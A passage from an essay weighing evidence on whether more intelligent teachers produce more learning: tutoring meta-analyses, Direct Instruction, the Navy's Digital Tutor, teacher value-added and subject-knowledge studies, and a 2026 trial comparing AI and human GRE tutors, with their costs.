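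*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a meta-analysis by Kulik and Fletcher, found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching in 50 evaluations of tutoring software, but here too the gain depended heavily on whether the researchers used local or standardised tests. Gains thus tend to cluster at about 0.7 to 0.9 SD on narrow tests for both human tutoring and good software, and at about 0.3 SD on broad tests for human tutoring. That might be a ceiling, or it might be because everyone uses similar methods and similar amounts of preparation.

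### Lessons that take years to write

Direct Instruction is a better test of what preparation can do. It is a family of scripted courses, mostly in primary-school subjects, which Siegfried Engelmann and his colleagues began developing in the 1960s. The designers write out what the teacher should say and ask, try the script on pupils and revise it where pupils go wrong. To teach a concept, they vary every irrelevant feature and then change one relevant feature at a time, much as in Goldman and Kearns's five-bird lesson. An ordinary teacher then delivers the script to a group.

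Stockard and colleagues (2018) pooled 328 studies from half a century in *The Effectiveness of Direct Instruction Curricula* and found average gains of about half a standard deviation in reading and mathematics. Pupils gained more when they had more of the programme, and the gains faded little. If this is right, teaching a whole group from a well-written script can help each pupil about as much as one-to-one tutoring. But many of the studies weren't randomised, and Stockard worked for an institute that promotes the method.

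Optimists can say that ordinary teaching lags well behind what people already know how to do. A long review of this research on the blog Nintil quotes a complaint that few schools have adopted Direct Instruction despite the evidence for it. Pessimists can answer that decades of work on Direct Instruction's scripts have produced a gain about as large as tutoring's, when optimists would have hoped for one several times as large.

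### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The largest credible gains come from a course that trained new sailors to maintain the United States Navy's computer networks. DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted them to gain in 16 weeks the skill that technicians normally take years to acquire. Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, describe the resulting software, the Digital Tutor, and evaluate it for an institute that had no part in building it.

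The builders put an unusual amount of work into the teaching. They interviewed the Navy's best technicians to find out which problems and insights had made them good. They auditioned experts by having each one teach a student for half an hour, and chose 24. These tutors taught a 16-week course, almost entirely one-to-one, while the builders recorded every session. Tutors and engineers turned the recordings into software one segment at a time, testing and revising each segment until students learned enough from it. The builders spent about half the money on finding the tutors and running the human-taught course. Matuschak's *DARPA Digital Tutor* quotes a news report that the company behind the software received more than $50 million from American government agencies, though this course may have accounted for only part of it.

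Sailors worked on real network equipment while the software tracked what they did. It asked them why something had or hadn't worked, rarely gave an answer or a direct hint, and set harder problems for those who finished early. The software could call a human instructor when it couldn't handle a conversation, and each day ended with a two-hour study session under a Navy instructor.

In the final test, in 2012, the evaluators compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course. They also tested 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years of experience, whom their commands had picked as especially capable. Teams of three repaired faulty networks for two and a half days. The Digital Tutor teams solved 104 problems, the experienced teams 52 and the classroom teams 33.

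| Test | Digital Tutor compared with classroom graduates | Digital Tutor compared with experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing networks, in teams | +7.98 SD | +4.19 SD |
| Written test of knowledge | +3.54 SD | +3.11 SD |
| Interview with senior technicians | +0.89 SD | +1.07 SD |
| Finding security faults, in teams | −0.03 SD | −0.97 SD |

The two largest figures mean much less than they seem to. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), a draft report on the same test, gives 1.13 and 0.85 SD instead. The difference comes from the choice of standard deviation. On a single problem, the Digital Tutor teams averaged 3.78 points out of 5 and the experienced teams 2.00. Scores on single problems had an SD of about 2.1, so the gap of 1.78 points is 0.85 SD. Over all the problems, the teams averaged 132 and 70 points, and the totals of the four teams in each group had an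 SD of only about 13. Dividing the gap of 62 points by 13 gives 4.8, which a correction for small samples reduces to 4.2. Neither 0.85 nor 4.2 is comparable with the effects in school trials, which divide by the variation between individual students.

An earlier test, in 2010, gives a more useful number because the sailors worked alone. Twenty sailors who had spent seven weeks with the Digital Tutor and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course tried to repair 15 faults. The Digital Tutor group averaged 26.6 points out of 75 and the classroom group averaged 5.7, a difference of 1.86 SD. Because the groups were so small, the true effect could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.6 SD, but even 1.1 SD is more than tutoring usually achieves on narrow tests.

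### Why these gains are so large

Differences in the sailors' ability don't explain the result. Those who used the Digital Tutor scored about 4 percentile points lower on the military's test of general ability than those in the classroom courses. The 12 classroom graduates in the final test were also the first in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, which should have favoured the classroom group. Still, assignment to the courses doesn't seem to have been random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

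Hours of instruction don't explain the difference either. At eight hours a day, seven weeks with the Digital Tutor came to about 280 hours, and the 19-week course came to about 760.

The tests account for more of the Digital Tutor's advantage. A commenter on *DARPA Digital Tutor*, a LessWrong post about the project, worried that the builders knew what the tests would contain and taught to them. The repair problems came from some 20,000 real requests for help, so they were at least realistic. But the builders designed the Digital Tutor course around the Navy's work, while the 35-week classroom course spent its last 16 weeks preparing sailors for civilian certificates. The interviews were harder to teach to, because senior technicians could ask what they liked after a common opening question. The technicians also didn't know which course a graduate had taken. On the interviews, the Digital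 Tutor's advantage over the classroom was 0.89 SD, about a quarter of its advantage on the written test.

The comparison with experienced technicians is less fair than it looks. Ships sent in those 20,000 requests because their own technicians couldn't solve the problems, so the test concentrated on what such technicians find hard. Years on the job also give little practice with rare faults. Fletcher and Morrison cite an Air Force program called Sherlock, in which 20 to 25 hours of training improved technicians' handling of difficult, rare faults about as much as four years of work. Beating years of experience is a real achievement, but a course can do it without extraordinary explanations, by giving people problems they would rarely meet on the job.

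Ordinary training was also a low standard to beat, since many graduates of the 19-week course scored zero on the repair problems. Those zeros shrink the standard deviation, which inflates the effect size.

The best evidence that the design mattered comes from security, the part of the course that went wrong. The Navy recalled the expert who was due to teach it, his hurried replacements taught much of it by lecture, and the software was based on that teaching. On the security exercise, the Digital Tutor teams scored 44% and the classroom teams 45%. If the Digital Tutor sailors had done well elsewhere only because they were keener or enjoyed trying something new, they should have done well at security too. With only four teams in each group, this could be chance, but the sailors taught by the human tutors had also done worse at security than experienced technicians, despite easily outscoring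 them on the written test.

The Digital Tutor supports the claim that a great deal of careful thought about teaching can produce much more learning than ordinary training does. It is weaker evidence that a far more intelligent teacher would add much, because human tutors had already achieved most of the gain. The sailors they taught beat experienced technicians by 2.09 SD on the written test. Graduates of the finished software scored 0.61 SD higher than the human-taught sailors on the parts of the test that both groups took. With 12 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to 1.4 SD. The human tutors were 24 experts who were chosen by audition and taught one-to-one for months, so they are a much higher standard for a far more intelligent teacher to beat than the usual tutors in research.

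The Digital Tutor's graduates probably still had room to improve. They averaged 2.65 on the interviewers' scale, where 5 meant knowing as much as the interviewers. But they had only had 16 weeks to learn, so this doesn't show whether better teaching would have taken them further or whether they just needed more practice.

### What a replication would need

A later version of the course trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed. Fletcher and Morrison report that six months later, all but one of those who had looked for work in computing had found it, at a median salary of $73,000. This is encouraging, and a course can't raise its hiring rate by teaching to a test. But there was no comparison group, so we don't know how the same people would have done after an ordinary course.

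Matuschak found the published descriptions of the software too thin to build on, so other researchers can't simply rebuild it. But they could repeat the method with another subject, such as statistics. They would need to randomly assign students to the new course or to an ordinary course with the same syllabus and hours. People who hadn't seen either course would write the test. Students would take it alone, then take another version a year later.

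Even that would not separate the effect of careful thought from the effects of individual attention and plentiful practice. A more direct experiment would randomly give some students the first draft of the course and others the tenth, with the same software, topics and hours. If the two groups' average results differed by 0.3 SD, researchers would need about 175 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Pessimists should expect the gains to stop after the first few rounds of revision, while optimists should expect them to continue for as long as the designers can still find out what students misunderstood.

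## Whether more able human teachers produce more learning

The builders of the Digital Tutor changed the explanations, the practice and the amount of individual attention all at once, so their results don't show how much a teacher's intelligence matters. Ordinary schools allow a more direct comparison, because teachers differ in ability but most do roughly the same job. If the more able teachers get better results, the size of the difference is the closest thing we have to a measurement of how much intelligence improves teaching.

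### How researchers measure a teacher's effect

A class's raw scores mostly reflect how strong the pupils were when they arrived. Economists therefore estimate a teacher's value added, which is how much better her pupils do than similar pupils with other teachers. A simple version of the equation is

score this year = a + b × last year's score + c × background + value added + everything else

where background covers things like family income and absences. Suppose that pupils with Anna's record usually score 0.20 SD below the average, and that Anna scores 0.05 SD below it. She is 0.15 SD ahead of the prediction. The average of these differences over the whole class is the estimate of her teacher's value added.

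One year's estimate of a teacher's effect is very noisy. If luck, illness and home life move each pupil's score by about 0.5 SD, they still move the average for a class of 25 by 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1 SD. Researchers deal with this noise by checking which teachers do well year after year. The estimates can also mislead if a school gives some teachers the keener pupils, because last year's scores don't fully measure keenness.

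*Can You Recognize an Effective Teacher When You Recruit One?* (Rockoff, Jacob and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that a New York City mathematics teacher one standard deviation above average in value added raises pupils' scores by about 0.10 SD more than an average teacher does, which is about a quarter of what a ten-year-old gains in a school year. *The Value of Smarter Teachers* (Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold) cites another estimate, that having a teacher who is one standard deviation better helps pupils more than taking ten children out of the class. So it matters a good deal who the teacher is, but value added doesn't show what makes one teacher better than another.

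### General intelligence

Rockoff and his co-authors invited all 602 new mathematics teachers of grades 4 to 8 in New York City to take a long survey. It included Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses visual patterns and requires no words or mathematics. They then compared the teachers' answers with how much their pupils learned that year.

| A teacher 1 SD higher on | Pupils' maths scores after one year |
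|---|---|
| Raven's intelligence test | +0.011 SD |
| Knowledge of mathematics for teaching | +0.019 SD |
| Combined measure of cognitive skills | +0.024 SD |
| Combined measure of other skills, such as conscientiousness and confidence | +0.025 SD |

The result for the intelligence test is small and could easily be chance, with a plausible range of about −0.01 to 0.035 SD. The combined measure of cognitive skills was a better predictor, but it isn't a pure measure of intelligence, because it included admission test scores, the selectivity of the teacher's college and whether she came through Teach for America, a programme that recruits graduates to teach in poor districts. Cognitive and other skills together accounted for only about 10% of the variance in teachers' effects. A new teacher's results in her first two years predicted her later results about three times as well as either measure.

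These figures may be too low. A school that hires a teacher with a weak academic record has probably seen another strength in her, such as a gift for handling children, and this would hide part of the benefit of ability. Only 333 teachers finished the survey, all of them in their first year, when many are still learning to keep order. But Rockoff and colleagues tested many possible predictors, and they warn that correcting for this would make the individual results look even weaker.

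Swedish data give a similar average. *One size fits all?* (Grönqvist and Vlachos, 2016) matched pupils to their own teachers, used cognitive scores from the tests that young men took for military service, and found that teachers' abilities had a negligible effect on the average pupil. But more intelligent teachers widened the gap between strong and weak pupils, while teachers who were better with people narrowed it. The 2008 version reported that a highly intelligent teacher helped strong pupils and could harm weaker ones. Since only men had to take the military tests, the evidence is weaker for women, who are most of the teachers in rich countries.

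Grönqvist and Vlachos also found that the two kinds of ability seem to complement each other, so intelligence is worth more in a teacher who is good with people. The Swedish average, which supports a pessimistic answer, doesn't show this. If intelligent teachers teach weaker pupils poorly because they misjudge what those pupils can follow, a teacher who judged this correctly might help everyone. The agent in question is supposed to be much better than humans at both mathematics and predicting people, and hardly anyone in the Swedish data can have been exceptional at both.

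### Knowledge of the subject

A chemistry teacher of average intelligence may know far more chemistry than a brilliant person who never studied it. Studies that measure what teachers know tend to find larger effects on student learning than studies that measure how intelligent teachers are.

Metzler and Woessmann (2012), in *The impact of teacher subject knowledge on student achievement*, used data from Peru, where researchers had tested both sixth-grade pupils and their teachers in mathematics and reading. They looked at small schools with one class per grade, in which the same teacher taught both subjects. Such schools allow a neat comparison:

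pupil's maths score − pupil's reading score = effect × (teacher's maths score − teacher's reading score) + other differences between the subjects

Metzler and Woessmann tested whether pupils do better in mathematics than in reading when their teacher knows mathematics better than reading. Because the comparison is within the same pupil and teacher, anything that affects both subjects equally cancels out, including the pupil's family and the teacher's diligence and general intelligence. After correcting for errors in the teachers' tests, they found that a teacher who knew 1 SD more mathematics raised pupils' mathematics scores by about 0.09 SD. The effect in reading was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The main weakness is that a teacher who knows more mathematics may also like it more and spend more of the day on it, so some of the 0.09 SD may come from extra time.

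Tessa Bold and colleagues studied primary schools in seven African countries, where many teachers had not mastered the material they were supposed to teach. They used the test scores of each pupil's current and previous year's teachers to estimate how much a teacher's knowledge helps at the time and how much of that benefit fades. They calculated that if all teachers had known their subjects to the official standard, the gap between what pupils knew after four years and what the curriculum expected would have been about a third smaller. This figure comes from a simulation and depends on their estimate of how fast the benefits of earlier teaching fade.

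The study by Hanushek and colleagues has the largest sample. It compared teachers' median scores in 31 countries on an international test of adults' numeracy and literacy with the PISA scores of some 490,000 fifteen-year-olds. When a country's teachers scored 1 SD above the average for these countries, its students scored 0.145 SD higher in mathematics and 0.092 SD higher in reading, after adjustments for family background, parents' skills, schools and spending. Comparing the two subjects within each country, a method similar to the one used in Peru, gave 0.11 SD.

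Teachers' and students' scores could be linked because some countries value learning more, so both groups do well. Hanushek and colleagues checked this by replacing the teachers' scores with those of people in 14 other occupations, such as managers, nurses and clerks. No other occupation's skills consistently predicted students' results. But in a country that values mathematics in particular, the best mathematicians might go into teaching and parents might also help with homework, and no comparison of countries can fully rule that out. *Do Smarter Teachers Make Smarter Students?* (2019), a shorter account of the same research, explains that the data also don't link students to their own teachers.

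The results point more to teachers' subject knowledge than to their general intelligence, although the titles refer to smarter teachers. When the analysis included teachers' numeracy and literacy together, numeracy predicted only students' mathematics scores and literacy predicted only their reading scores, whereas general intelligence should have helped with both.

Teachers also need to know how to teach their subject. The New York survey measured this with a test developed at the University of Michigan, which covers skills such as explaining an idea in several ways and explaining why a method works as well as how to carry it out. For example, a teacher may be able to divide by a fraction without being able to explain why turning it upside down and multiplying works. Scores on this test predicted pupils' results slightly better than the intelligence test did, but the difference of 0.008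 SD is well within the margin of error. The scores had a correlation of 0.49 with intelligence, so intelligent people seem to acquire this knowledge more readily, or at least to do better on tests of it.

### What a straight line predicts

Suppose each standard deviation of teacher ability continued to add 0.10 to 0.15 SD to pupils' scores, even far above the human range. A teacher 10 SD above the average would then add 1 to 1.5 SD, which would move a median pupil to between the 84th and 93rd percentiles. An optimist might find this disappointing, but it would exceed almost anything schools have achieved on broad tests.

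The sum depends heavily on which study one starts from, and on what its standard deviation measures.

| Starting point | Gain per SD | Ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| New York, intelligence test, one year | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| New York, cognitive skills, one year | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| Peru, mathematical knowledge | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 31 countries, SD of national medians, mathematics, ten grades | 0.145 | 1.45 |
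| 31 countries, SD of individual adults, mathematics, ten grades | 0.57 | 5.7 |

The last two rows come from the same study. One standard deviation on the adult numeracy test is about 14 points among national medians but 55 points among individual adults. The median teachers of Finland and Chile also differ by 55 points, and Hanushek and colleagues estimate that closing this gap would raise Chilean students' mathematics scores by 0.57 SD.

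So the teacher who adds 1.45 SD isn't superhuman. Ten standard deviations of the national medians come to about 141 points. Added to the average teacher's 292, that makes 433 on a scale that runs to 500. If scores follow a bell curve, about one adult in 1,300 does that well. A teacher 10 SD above average, measured by the spread among individuals, would need 842 points, which is far above the test's maximum. The predicted gain from that teacher is 5.7 SD, which would put the median pupil ahead of all but about one in 170 million of today's pupils. At least one of these extrapolations must be badly wrong, and probably all of them are.

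Another difference is that the international figures accumulate over ten grades, whereas the New York figures cover one year. If gains never faded, the New York figures would imply a total gain of 2.4 SD after ten years with a teacher 10 SD above average in cognitive skills. If half of the accumulated gain faded each year, the total would level off at about 0.48 SD, twice the first year's gain.

Even if everyone agreed on the units, we couldn't determine from data on human teachers whether the line stays straight. Suppose the true gain follows one of these four curves, where x is the teacher's ability in standard deviations above average.

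| Gain in pupils' scores | Teacher at 1 SD | Teacher at 2 SD | Teacher at 10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−x/3)) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| High ceiling: 3 × (1 − e^(−x/30)) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Straight line: 0.1x | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Accelerating: 0.1x + 0.01x² | 0.11 | 0.24 | 2.00 |

Few teachers are more than 2 SD above average, and up to that point the first three curves differ by at most 0.05 SD. The New York results were uncertain by about that much for a teacher at 2 SD. But at 10 SD, the largest gain in the table is seven times the smallest.

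The evidence suggests that the more a teacher already knows about a subject, the less further knowledge of it helps her pupils. The effect in Peru was nearly five times the effect of mathematical knowledge for teaching in New York. This comparison is rough, because the tests differed and only the Peruvian figure includes a correction for measurement error, which makes it larger. Bold's calculation also suggests that knowledge matters a great deal where teachers lack it. A teacher who can't add fractions can't teach them, so learning to add them helps her pupils a lot. After that, a course in abstract algebra may not help them at all.

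There is also good reason to expect learning to rise more with a tutor's ability than with a schoolteacher's. In a 50-minute lesson with 25 pupils, a teacher can give each of them two minutes of undivided attention. She follows a syllabus, uses someone else's textbook and has little time to consider why one child keeps getting long division wrong, so she would have little chance to use exceptional intelligence. Measuring how much intelligence helps in one-to-one teaching would require comparing tutors of different ability with the same training and hours, and none of the studies of schoolteachers does that. Those studies also can't measure the value of a new notation, because a schoolteacher who invented one would be very unlikely to be in the sample.

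### When expertise gets in the way

More knowledge may even make some teachers worse at predicting what beginners find hard. In *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers*, Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino (2003) asked 48 trainee teachers to judge how difficult algebra problems would be for pupils. Some were story problems, such as working out how many hours a waiter worked if he is paid $7 an hour, gets $60 in tips and takes home $81. Others were bare equations, such as 7x + 60 = 81.

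Trainees who knew more mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems. But in research by Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger, high-school students solved about two thirds of the story problems and fewer than half of the matching equations. A beginner can take the $60 away from the $81 and work out how many sevens are left without any algebra. To solve the equation, she first has to know what 7x means. Someone who has read equations fluently for years no longer notices this step.

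Nathan and Petrosino measured what trainees believed, but didn't test whether pupils learned less from the trainees who knew more mathematics. The results from New York and Peru suggest that teachers' knowledge helps on balance, so the blind spot probably reduces the benefit of expertise without eliminating it. The blind spot would also help explain the Swedish finding, because weaker pupils are the first to fall behind when a teacher overlooks steps that beginners need.

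University teaching shows even less benefit from expertise. John Hattie and Herbert Marsh (1996) pooled 58 studies that compared academics' research with the quality of their teaching and found an average correlation of 0.06. At that level, research productivity accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in teaching quality.

This is weaker evidence about intelligence than it seems. Nearly all academics are able people who know far more than first-year students need, and a correlation is bound to be small when everybody in the sample is near the top. Professors who publish a lot may also have less time to prepare classes. And most of the studies measured teaching by students' ratings, which may reflect a teacher's charm more than how much students learned. Ratings were also misleading in New York, where mentors who visited classrooms rated extraverted teachers markedly higher, although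 extraversion had no detectable effect on pupils' mathematics.

### A tested method against an experienced lecturer

In 2011 Louis Deslauriers, Ellen Schelew and Carl Wieman published an experiment that measured learning directly. It compared two groups of about 270 engineering students each, taking the same physics course at the University of British Columbia. For one week, an experienced lecturer with high student ratings gave one group its usual lectures. Deslauriers and Schelew, who had little teaching experience, taught the other. They had students read a few pages before class, then spent the class setting problems, letting students discuss them and responding to their mistakes.

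Students in both groups took a short multiple-choice test soon afterwards. Those taught by the experienced lecturer averaged 41%, and those taught by the novices averaged 74%. Guessing would have given 23%. The difference is about 2.5 standard deviations, more than Bloom reported for tutoring.

There are reasons to doubt an effect that large. The novices were also the experimenters, so they wanted the method to work, and they had helped write the test and knew what was in it. Their students may have tried harder because the week was a change, and attendance in their group rose sharply. The test covered three hours of teaching, came almost immediately afterwards and didn't count towards the students' grades, so not everyone took it. Each group had only one team of teachers, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the teachers. Scott Freeman and colleagues (2014) provide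 a more believable estimate. They pooled 225 studies of science and mathematics courses that replaced some lecturing with active work by students, and found an average gain of 0.47 SD on exams and similar tests.

Even a gain of 0.47 SD is about twenty times the gain the New York study found for 1 SD of teachers' cognitive skills. The tests aren't comparable, but it seems safe to say that replacing a lecture with a better method helps more than replacing the lecturer with a somewhat more intelligent one. Pessimists can add that teachers don't need to be geniuses to use the method. Optimists can reply that developing it involved a Nobel laureate and a whole field of researchers, and that universities had lectured for centuries before anyone tested the alternative properly. Schoolteachers rarely invent methods, so studies of their ability don't measure this benefit of intelligence.

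### Would a far more intelligent teacher have a blind spot?

Suppose that teachers judge a pupil by starting from their own understanding and then adjusting towards the pupil's, as the research on tutors' misjudgements suggests. Let the gap be the distance between what the teacher and the pupil understand, and let a be the fraction of it that the teacher allows for. Then

error = (1 − a) × gap

A teacher who is 10 units ahead of a pupil and allows for 80% of the gap will overestimate the pupil by 2 units. A teacher who is 100 units ahead and also allows for 80% will overestimate the pupil by 20, and would have to allow for 98% to do as well as the first. If a far more intelligent agent judged people in this way, its intelligence could easily make it a worse teacher. It might never have found fractions difficult, so it would have no memory of confusion to draw on.

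But a more intelligent agent could start from what pupils of the same age usually get wrong instead of from its own understanding of the problem. An adult who has never been afraid of the dark can still learn from experience which children will want the light on. The trainees' mistake about algebra was factual, and any of them could have corrected it by giving both kinds of problem to a few dozen pupils.

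That also means removing this blind spot required a simple experiment, not great intelligence, and human teachers could learn the result from a book. But a mathematics course contains hundreds of such steps, most of which nobody has checked, and each pupil has different gaps. A teacher that could work out from a few answers which steps a pupil was missing would have an advantage over one who had to wait for the research.

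A far more intelligent teacher could still have a blind spot, even though we defined it partly by its skill at prediction. Being good at prediction in general doesn't guarantee having the right evidence, and there is much more writing by people who understand algebra than by people who still misunderstand it. An agent that had learned mainly from books might know the subject perfectly and still be a poor judge of beginners until it had taught some. Comparisons of weaker and stronger AI models as tutors test whether this happens in practice.

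An easy way to check a particular teacher is to have it predict a pupil's mistakes before a lesson. A teacher with the experts' blind spot would expect the pupil to solve 7x + 60 = 81 but get stuck on the word problem about the waiter.

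## AI tutors compared with human tutors and with each other

Schoolteachers who differ in intelligence also differ in training, experience and pupils, so it is hard to tell how much intelligence affects their teaching. Language models are easier to compare because researchers can give a weak model and a strong one the same instructions, similar students and the same amount of time. They can also include human tutors in the same trial. If greater intelligence makes teaching much better, students of the stronger models should learn more.

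### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of this kind, compared AI tutors with human experts and with no tutoring. The company Handshake AI ran the trial in the summer of 2026. The 2,383 participants were adults with a median age of 21, and they prepared for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use for admissions. Most took either the mathematics or the verbal section, and a few took both. The company paid participants $50 a session, whatever their score.

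Each student first answered 27 questions and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. Students were then randomly assigned to one of three groups for an hour. One group had an AI tutor that wrote a lesson plan, set practice problems and discussed them by typed chat. Another had a human tutor on a video call, and a control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Then everyone answered 27 new questions without help. About half the students took the two versions of the test in the opposite order from the rest, so that an easier second test wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

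Each section had nine human tutors, who had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for the exam for at least five years. Both human and AI tutors saw the student's mistakes on the first test but did not see the second test. Each section had 13 AI tutors, 12 of which were the same in both. The table shows how much scores rose with those 12, adjusted for starting scores.

| Tutor | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
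|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 | 13.1 to 17.8 |
| *Human expert* | *14.9* | *12.4 to 17.3* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8 to 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 12.0 to 16.2 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 11.3 to 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 11.1 to 15.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
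| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 9.8 to 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| *No tutor* | *7.8* | *5.8 to 9.7* |

The control group's 7.8-point gain presumably came from reviewing their mistakes and getting used to the test. An hour with an AI tutor added about 6.2 points to that, and an hour with a human tutor added about 7.0. Each addition equals a little under two more correct answers out of 27, or roughly 0.3 SD.

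Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring are equivalent. This is a stronger claim than finding no difference, because a small trial will often miss a real difference. They required the whole plausible range for the gap to lie within 4.09 points, a generous margin because it is more than half of what the human tutors added. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, and the range, from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more, was well within that margin. At the ends of the range, the AI tutors provided about 70% and about 115% of the human tutors' benefit.

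Students tutored by AI gained 0.88 points more than the human tutors' students in the mathematics section, but 2.19 points less in the verbal section. The researchers couldn't show that AI and human tutoring were equivalent in the verbal section, where the difference ranged from 0.07 to 4.31 points in the human tutors' favour.

The trial also had few human tutors. Only 140 sessions had a human tutor, and some tutors taught about 20 students while others taught only one, so a few unusually good or bad tutors could have shifted the human average. The main analysis accounts for this, but a simpler check that also accounts for it did not establish equivalence in either section.

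According to the abstract, the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven topics. That comparison favours the AI tutors because, with 13 to choose from, one will usually do well on any given topic by luck.

### Whether the stronger models taught more

The 12 AI tutors ranged from Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, to much more capable ones such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 5. The best and worst differed by only 3.9 points, about what we should expect if all 12 taught equally well. Each tutor's average has a typical random error of about 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest of 12 random draws from a bell curve are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3.9 points. The researchers' own test also found no sign of real differences (p = .755, meaning that equally good tutors would produce differences at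 least this large about three times in four).

The tutors' ranking doesn't follow their general ability. Opus 5 ranked below the older Opus 4.8 and slightly below GPT-5.4 mini, a small, fast model. The cleanest comparison is between two settings of the same model, Opus 4.8. Students gained 13.6 points with its reasoning turned off and 16.0 with it turned up very high. More reasoning may have helped, but the true difference could be anywhere from about −1 to 6 points.

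This is the most direct evidence so far on whether more intelligent tutors teach better. It favours the view that greater intelligence helps little, but it can't rule out a benefit large enough to matter. By a rough calculation from the table, the tutors' true effects could still have a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. Tutoring added about 6 points on average, so a tutor one standard deviation above the average might be adding a third more than the average tutor. The researchers had about 160 students with each tutor, and would have needed about 900 with each to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between two particular tutors.

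A stronger model also has little chance to use its knowledge when tutoring for the GRE. The test's mathematics goes no further than a second high-school course in algebra, which most of these models can do easily. A stronger model could help more only through better judgement about the student, and one hour leaves little time to use it.

Students with AI tutors averaged about 48% on the first test and 62% on the second. They still got more than a third of the questions wrong, so running out of things to learn doesn't explain the similar results. Limited time may be a better explanation. They answered about 21 practice problems each in the hour. Koedinger and colleagues found that students typically need about seven practice opportunities per skill, so 21 problems are enough for about three skills, unless one problem can train several at once. Pessimists would expect any competent tutor to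 reach roughly this limit.

Slow replies could have hidden only a small advantage of the stronger models. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to answer and GPT-5.4 mini took 2. In the mathematics sessions, each extra 10 seconds of waiting was associated with about 5.2 fewer messages from the student, each additional message with 0.052 more problems solved correctly, and each additional correct problem with a gain 0.56 points larger. Even if all three links are causal, an extra 29 seconds would reduce the gain by 2.9 × 5.2 × 0.052 × 0.56, or about 0.4 points.

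### What the experts preferred

Northcutt and colleagues showed 51 experienced GRE tutors pairs of lesson plans that two AI tutors had written for the same student, without saying which model had written which. The human tutors judged whether each plan covered the right concepts in a sensible order, and whether its practice problems were accurate and suitably difficult. They clearly preferred some models to others and especially liked Anthropic's Opus models, but the three Opus tutors ranked first, sixth and tenth for student learning.

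Accuracy also seems to have mattered surprisingly little. Students could press a button when they disagreed with the marked answer to a practice problem, and those taught mathematics by GPT-5.4 mini did so for about 11% of the problems they answered. Some of these students were probably wrong, but experts also tended to give lower ratings to problems from models whose students disputed more answers. Yet GPT-5.4 mini's students gained nearly as much as the average for the 12.

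The researchers also searched the transcripts for six habits that research on teaching recommends, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Human tutors scored lowest overall. They asked students to attempt a problem within their first five messages in only 10% of sessions, while every AI tutor did so in at least 59%. But the human tutors' students gained more than the students of nine of the 12 AI tutors. The searches looked for particular wordings and may not work equally well on speech and typed chat, so the habit scores are weak evidence.

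One explanation is that in an hour of tutoring, it makes little difference which of several competent plans the tutor follows. In the earlier formula for choosing among explanations, σ would then be small, and searching for a better explanation would gain little. Another possible explanation is that the experts are wrong about what makes a plan good. If so, a model that writes what experts like is no better at teaching, and a teacher that had discovered what works might do better than all 12. To find out, a tutor would have to learn from students' later test scores rather than from experts' opinions.

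We also don't know how much better these models could teach with better instructions. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions short. In a small pilot, students gained about 14 points with short instructions and 9 with long, detailed ones. Later, with two newer models, the gains were about 15 points with short instructions and 19 with long ones. Chance could explain both differences, and in the second comparison the groups took part at different times.

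The trial also had no group that only worked through practice problems, so we can't tell how much of the 6 points came from talking with the tutor and how much from solving suitable problems. Students took the second test straight after the lesson and were not tested again a month later. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out too late to be included. Handshake AI both funded and wrote the study, though it has released the data for others to check. The trial has one great advantage over those of Khanmigo and the University of Maryland's assistant. Most students hardly used those tools, but here students had to work with the tutor to be counted.

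### What the tutoring cost

Northcutt and colleagues found Gemma 4 31B equivalent to a human tutor, and running it cost about 7 cents per session. They priced the human tutor at $75 an hour, based on a rate that a test-preparation company published in 2018. Per point of average gain, Gemma cost about half a cent and the human cost $4.81, or 918 times as much. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 per session, more than 300 times as much as Gemma. Its students gained 2.6 points more than Gemma's, but that difference could easily be chance.

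The evidence that AI tutors are equivalent to human tutors is weaker for a single model than for all the models together. The plausible range for Gemma ran from 3.93 points worse than the human tutors to 1.75 points better. At the bottom of that range, Gemma would provide less than half of the human tutors' benefit.

The calculation also includes in each tutor's gain the 7.8 points that students gained without a tutor. If we count only the gain beyond the control group's, a point costs about 1.3 cents with Gemma and $10.60 with a human, about 840 times as much, which hardly changes the conclusion. But the AI's cost covers only computing, not the design of the website or the staff who ran the sessions.

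The student's time matters much more. Suppose that an hour of it is worth $20.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Human tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | $0.07 | $75 |
| Student's hour | $20 | $20 |
| Points gained beyond the control group | 5.3 | 7.1 |
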